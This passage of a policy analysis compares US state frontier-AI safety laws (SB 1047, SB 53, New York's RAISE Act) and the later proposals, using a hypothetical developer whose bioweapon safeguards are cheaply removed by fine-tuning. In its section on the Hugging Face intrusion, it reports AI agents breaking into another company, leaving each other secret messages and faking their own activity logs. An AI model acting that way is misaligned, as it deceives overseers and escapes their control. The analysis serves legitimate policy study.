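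In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a text that applied to any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, however little the fine-tuning cost. Larkfield would have needed reasonable assurance about such copies, and a 30% success rate doesn't provide it. Its best argument would have been that nobody outside the company could make such a copy. Most of its safety showing would then have been about locks, passwords and staff vetting, with very little about biology.

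The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes Larkfield's $5,000 copy and the cheap modifications that worried the bill's supporters, which looks like a drafting mistake. The state could have answered that the copy was still a covered model because its original training cost more than $100 million. Larkfield also had to explain in its protocol how its tests assessed later modifications, whatever they cost. Its lawyers would certainly have raised the literal reading, but the company would have been unwise to rely on it.

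SB 53 does not set a standard for the fine-tuned copy to meet. Larkfield may not have to publish the 12 successes if its framework doesn't call for fine-tuning tests. But advertising the 300 failed attacks without mentioning the successes could be misleading.

New York's amended act has slightly stricter wording. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Larkfield could satisfy California with a paragraph saying that it considers the risk of modified copies, but New York could more easily object that the paragraph lacked detail.

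### Whether Larkfield could release the model

The earlier bans set no numerical threshold to compare with Larkfield's 1% bound. Even if they had, a per-attempt figure would not have been enough, because a court would also have needed to know how many attackers were likely, how often they would try, and what they could do with the model's help.

The result is doubtful under the February and June versions of SB 1047 because their bans covered what someone "may be able to" do with the model, or what it "can" enable, and an intelligence agency could steal the weights and make a dangerous copy. The final text used "will" instead, so Larkfield could have argued that a theft followed by an attack was unlikely.

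The bans in the final SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also differed on where the risk had to come from. SB 1047's ban applied whatever the source of the risk. If Larkfield's security had been poor, a thief could have taken the weights even if the company had no customers, so the ban would have kept the model off the market without removing the danger. In AGORA's copy of the RAISE Act, the ban applied only if deploying the model "would create" the risk. A New York court would have had to ask how much putting the model on sale increased the chance of theft. New York's wording makes more sense for a release ban, but it leaves the danger from a badly guarded model to the rules on security.

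If Larkfield published the weights instead of selling access, the 300 failed attempts would hardly matter, because anyone could pay $5,000 to remove the safeguards. The company would have found it very hard to justify that release under any version of SB 1047 or under the original RAISE Act. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would still allow it, provided Larkfield's framework did.

### Who would check the results

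The June 2024 text would have given an outsider the most control over release. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before offering a model to the public. An auditor who doubted Larkfield's evidence about fine-tuned copies could have refused to sign, and the company would have had to improve its case or find another auditor. The final text would have started audits two years earlier but made them annual, so a release would no longer have had to wait for one.

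New York will have more officials and experts looking at Larkfield than California does, even though New York repealed its release ban. Large developers must register with the new office by 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the governor has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the new office review companies' frameworks.

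Experts at that centre could notice that 300 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of one in 1,000. But the amended act's disclosure duties don't require Larkfield to give them access to its model or to wait for their opinion before releasing the model.

### If an attack follows

Suppose eight months after the release, an attacker finds a new way past the safeguards and kills 200 people with a pathogen. Under the final SB 1047, Larkfield's maximum penalty would have been $15 million (10% of $150 million) for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The February and June versions based the penalty on all development costs except labour, so their maximums would have been at least as high.

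At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, California would have to prove 15 separate violations to reach SB 1047's $15 million. If Larkfield's annual revenue is just above $500 million, $15 million is about 11 days of revenue, the original RAISE Act's $10 million is about a week, and $1 million is less than a day.

Larkfield might owe none of these amounts, because the attack would not by itself prove a violation under any of the six texts. A company that had tested carefully could also argue that nobody knew of the method. Even a $15 million penalty would be only $75,000 for each person killed, so negligence claims by the victims' families could cost Larkfield far more.

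The texts differ more sharply over a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose Larkfield discovers that someone has copied its weights, and its own tests show how easily the thief could make the model give weapons advice. Every version of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required a report to the state within 72 hours. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only when it "results in death or bodily injury", and the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition. Larkfield could therefore keep the theft from both states until it led to injury or death, when a warning would be much less useful.

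### If Larkfield's own report calls the risk serious

In a variation on this case, the facts are the same except that Larkfield's final report before release concludes there is a serious risk that someone will get past the safeguards within a year and use the model to cause mass casualties. The executives read the report and decide to release the model anyway.

SB 53 still permits the release if Larkfield's framework allows it and the published summary includes the conclusion. The amended RAISE Act does too, once the company has filed its disclosure statement. If the framework commits Larkfield to holding back any model with a serious risk, the release violates the framework and therefore both laws.

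All three versions of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would probably have prohibited the release. "Serious" doesn't mean "unreasonable," and Larkfield could have argued that the model's value to medicine justified the danger. But its own report would have been the state's best evidence against that argument. In New York, the original act's rule on human attackers allowed Larkfield to claim that the attack was unforeseeable, but the report would have made that claim hard to defend too.

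The report's writers would face pressure in either case. Under a release ban, the word "serious" could keep Larkfield from releasing its model, so managers would have a strong reason to ask for "moderate" instead. They have less reason to ask under SB 53, which lets the company release the model whichever word the report uses. If they change the word without believing the change is justified, the published summary could break the law.

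## Whether disclosure laws lead towards a duty to show safety

SB 53 lets Larkfield release a model that Larkfield itself has reported to be seriously risky, as long as the company's framework allows the release. Some policy researchers see such a law as an early stage that will produce the evidence, auditors and expertise among officials that stricter rules need. Others fear that no American government will ever require more of developers than disclosure.

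### What each side expects

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), argues that a government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the act makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. The report says the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation, get fuller reports of serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led the working group that first outlined this approach, so he was partly defending his own design.

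Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as "information infrastructure" for future policy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's 2026 audit laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

These writers do not all want the same next step. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation also expects SB 53's reports to help legislators refine the law, but it praises the act for not requiring approval before release. Better evidence could persuade legislators that a duty to show safety is unnecessary. Ziosi and colleagues come closest to predicting such a duty, because they expect many governments to want confidence in a developer's safety tests before allowing a release.

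Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, raised the opposite worry in November 2025. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the act a good first step for California but a poor model for Congress. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak law, whereas Congress may take years to amend one even when most members agree. A federal copy could therefore preserve SB 53's gaps. In ARI's starkest example, a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already deployed, and nothing in the act requires the company to reduce that risk. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

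ARI was writing about federal law, but disclosure could also become a ceiling without action by Congress. Companies could treat it as a settlement and resist further requirements, and other states could copy the weaker text because a governor has already agreed to sign it.

If disclosure is a stepping stone to a duty to show safety, states that require it are likely to add checks later, partly because of what companies disclosed. If it is a ceiling, legislators are likely to cut stronger proposals back to SB 53's text, companies to oppose additions, and Congress to adopt similar duties while barring stricter ones. Other states are likely to copy SB 53 in either case, so copying alone isn't evidence for one view over the other.

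### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of whether SB 53 would bring a dangerous incident to light, and the law did not do so. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Hugging Face itself announced it had detected an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, supplied much of the detail, but only because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

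At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In the act's text, as AGORA reproduces it, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident plainly don't cover the attack. They require death, injury or a catastrophe that has happened, and nobody reported any.

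The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to rule out. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion arguably does not apply because the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, which is not designed to elicit false logs.

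The deception must also point to a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test had not made mass casualties or billion-dollar damage more likely. The state could reply that a model able to hide from its developer while breaking into another company would be very hard to stop if it attempted something worse. Snow's conclusion is reasonable, but other readings are also plausible, and no court has ruled on it.

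Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting requirement. The bill's final text counted a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of its controls, as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. But the bill's ban on using a dangerous model might not have helped, because it exempted use exclusively for reasonable evaluation.

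The gap dates from September 2025, when SB 53 was narrowed. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* contrasted the narrowed bill with New York's, which at the time still covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm. New York has since adopted California's definition.

If companies have to report few incidents, legislators learn little from the reports, which is a serious problem for the view that disclosure laws are a stepping stone to a duty to show safety. In September 2026 Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website, and SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

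The confidential summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state may have been more informative, but the public can't tell.

### What states have done with the model

Until early 2026, the ceiling view fitted events well. New York replaced its release ban with California's text. MultiState noted that the new text also left out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes "an emerging consensus" on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

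Colorado made a comparable retreat outside frontier AI. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, but Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

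The White House opposed a disclosure bill in Utah. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed the bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Trump administration has not accepted disclosure as a settlement. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

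Illinois is the best evidence for the view that disclosure laws lead towards a duty to show safety. In May 2026, its legislature took the disclosure template and added compulsory audits. The Hugging Face attack came two months later, so it can't explain the change. However, the auditors will mostly check whether companies follow the companies' own frameworks, and they cannot block a model's release.

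California's auditing laws of September 2026 are voluntary for frontier developers. But the day after signing them, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California therefore requires an outside check on whether a companion chatbot is safe for children, but not on whether a frontier model could help someone kill thousands of people. This difference is hard to justify by the size of the harms, and easier to justify by how well auditors can test for them.

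State Senator Josh Becker has since announced a Frontier AI Safety Act for California. It would make major developers devote a set share of their research spending to safety, report that spending publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). As KALW describes it, the bill has no release condition, so developers could keep releasing models while they pay for safety research. Becker's own comparison supports a stricter rule. He asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, which is an argument for withholding unsafe models. KALW also doesn't mention a liability shield, such as the presumption of reasonable care that McNerney dropped from SB 813.

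### California's proposals of November 2026

The strongest challenge to the ceiling view came from Newsom. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including some measures from the bill he had vetoed. Earlier that month, his office had answered critics of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said the state had designed to be updated.

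The agencies' report appeared in mid-November. The table compares its main proposals with the two earlier texts. The descriptions of the proposals come from Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
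|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for safety measures | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Testing and verification through training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut its model down | No duty | The developer must demonstrate that it can, and the state may order it in an emergency |
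| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours, with more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | None in the governor's summary |

Several of these proposals would restore what legislators cut from SB 53 in September 2025. Others would go beyond SB 1047 by letting the state limit how far companies use AI to design new AI, and by having it license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them, a problem that assigning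 auditors would address.

How close this comes to a duty to show safety depends on what happens when a verifier is not satisfied. Suppose a state standard required that nobody be able to restore a model's help with biological weapons for a few thousand dollars, and a licensed verifier had to confirm this before release. Larkfield then could not release its model until it had dealt with the 12 successes on its fine-tuned copy. No version of SB 1047 would have given an outside judgement about safety so much force, except perhaps the June 2024 text with its audit certificates. If verifiers only had to send their findings to the state, Larkfield could release the model as it can now, though officials would know much more about it.

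The emergency power puts the burden of proof on the state. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. If the evidence was ambiguous, the model would keep running. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. But the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, so the developer would have to go to court to overturn it.

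In the published summaries, a developer is explicitly asked to *demonstrate* only that it can turn its model off. An auditor can test this by watching and timing a shutdown. Testing whether a model is safe is much harder, because nobody can observe that a company has ruled out every dangerous use.

None of this is law yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators return on 7 December. According to HeadTopics' repost of the CalMatters article, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", and Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation. Anthropic, at least, is not arguing that California should stop at SB 53.

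The stepping-stone view predicts proposals like these better than it explains them. SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incident reports, or the Department of Technology's first advice on updating the act's definitions, until January 2027. Newsom acted before either arrived, in response to hacks that had come to light without the law's help and to public alarm about them. SB 53 still left the legislature with less to argue about, because it had already made companies write frameworks that verifiers could check and given the state an office to receive reports.

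### Whether Congress will freeze or raise the standard

Congress could preempt state laws, overriding them with a federal law. A federal ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules than Congress, while a floor would displace only weaker state laws. ARI's worry about SB 53 being frozen applies to a ceiling.

Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to limit it through both Congress and the executive branch. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement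 that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's 2024 act. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. The executive branch can sue states, withhold money and discourage legislators, as it did in Utah, but it can't write a national standard of conduct by itself.

The House drafts came closer to what ARI feared. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft with twice-yearly audits, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the freeze.

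Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. One clause would stop states from adding to developers' duties in three categories, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That would block much of what California proposed in November. A ban on releasing dangerous models does not obviously fall into any of these categories, so the clause might stop a state from requiring an audit but leave it free to forbid a release. Developers would dispute that reading.

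On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the clause a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, which makes a federal ceiling on state protections less likely. But they lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy".

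Industry has not settled on a position either. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies needed a harmonised national approach. A federal floor would not guarantee one, since states could still add different requirements. EPIC's Alan Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, companies might get nearly uniform rules without Congress forbidding stricter state laws.

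Some federal proposals would make evaluation a condition of release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This would mainly be a burden of production, because the condition is taking part rather than passing. Leadership Now Project, a business group, went further in November 2026, calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has enacted neither idea.

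### OpenAI's proposals and the White House accord

OpenAI has changed its position more than any other large developer. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026, after an attack by its agents, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget reported that OpenAI wanted monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

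In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but described California's new auditing laws as a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI had already argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle these risks, but it had since changed its view of how much the law should demand.

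The company also proposed that developers make safety cases before major training runs continue. This is the closest any leading developer has come to endorsing a duty to show safety, and it would apply before release. The rule would be stricter than any version of SB 1047 if a regulator had to accept the safety case, because no version made a developer wait for an official's approval before training. If developers approved their own safety cases, the rule would resemble the protocols of July 2024, with the same risk that a developer would be too easily convinced.

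Three weeks after OpenAI called for national rules, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In a Mondaq article, lawyers at WilmerHale contrasted the accord's reliance on self-regulation with California's approach.

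State law could give the accord some force anyway. If a company told the public that it managed catastrophic risk through the accord's controls but had never set them up, it might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements. It could avoid breaking the ban by openly leaving the accord.

The legislators who wrote the three state laws have also turned to voluntary measures. In September 2026 Wiener, Didech and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said the pact should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, according to KTVU.

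### The European comparison

In Europe, several of these companies have already accepted something close to a duty to show safety. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to define an acceptable level of systemic risk in advance, include a safety margin, and proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

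A signatory must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. SB 53 once contained a similar duty to give reasons, but California's legislators removed it. The safety margin is similar to language in the February 2024 text of SB 1047, which trade associations called impossible to satisfy.

The companies' willingness to sign doesn't prove that the science is ready, because developers write their own acceptance criteria and could make them lenient. But the AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, so a weak justification is riskier for the company than a weak framework is in California. If Larkfield had signed the code, its executives would have to do more to release the model than publish the finding of a serious risk of mass casualties. They would have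 to conclude that the risk was acceptable and defend that conclusion in writing to a regulator.
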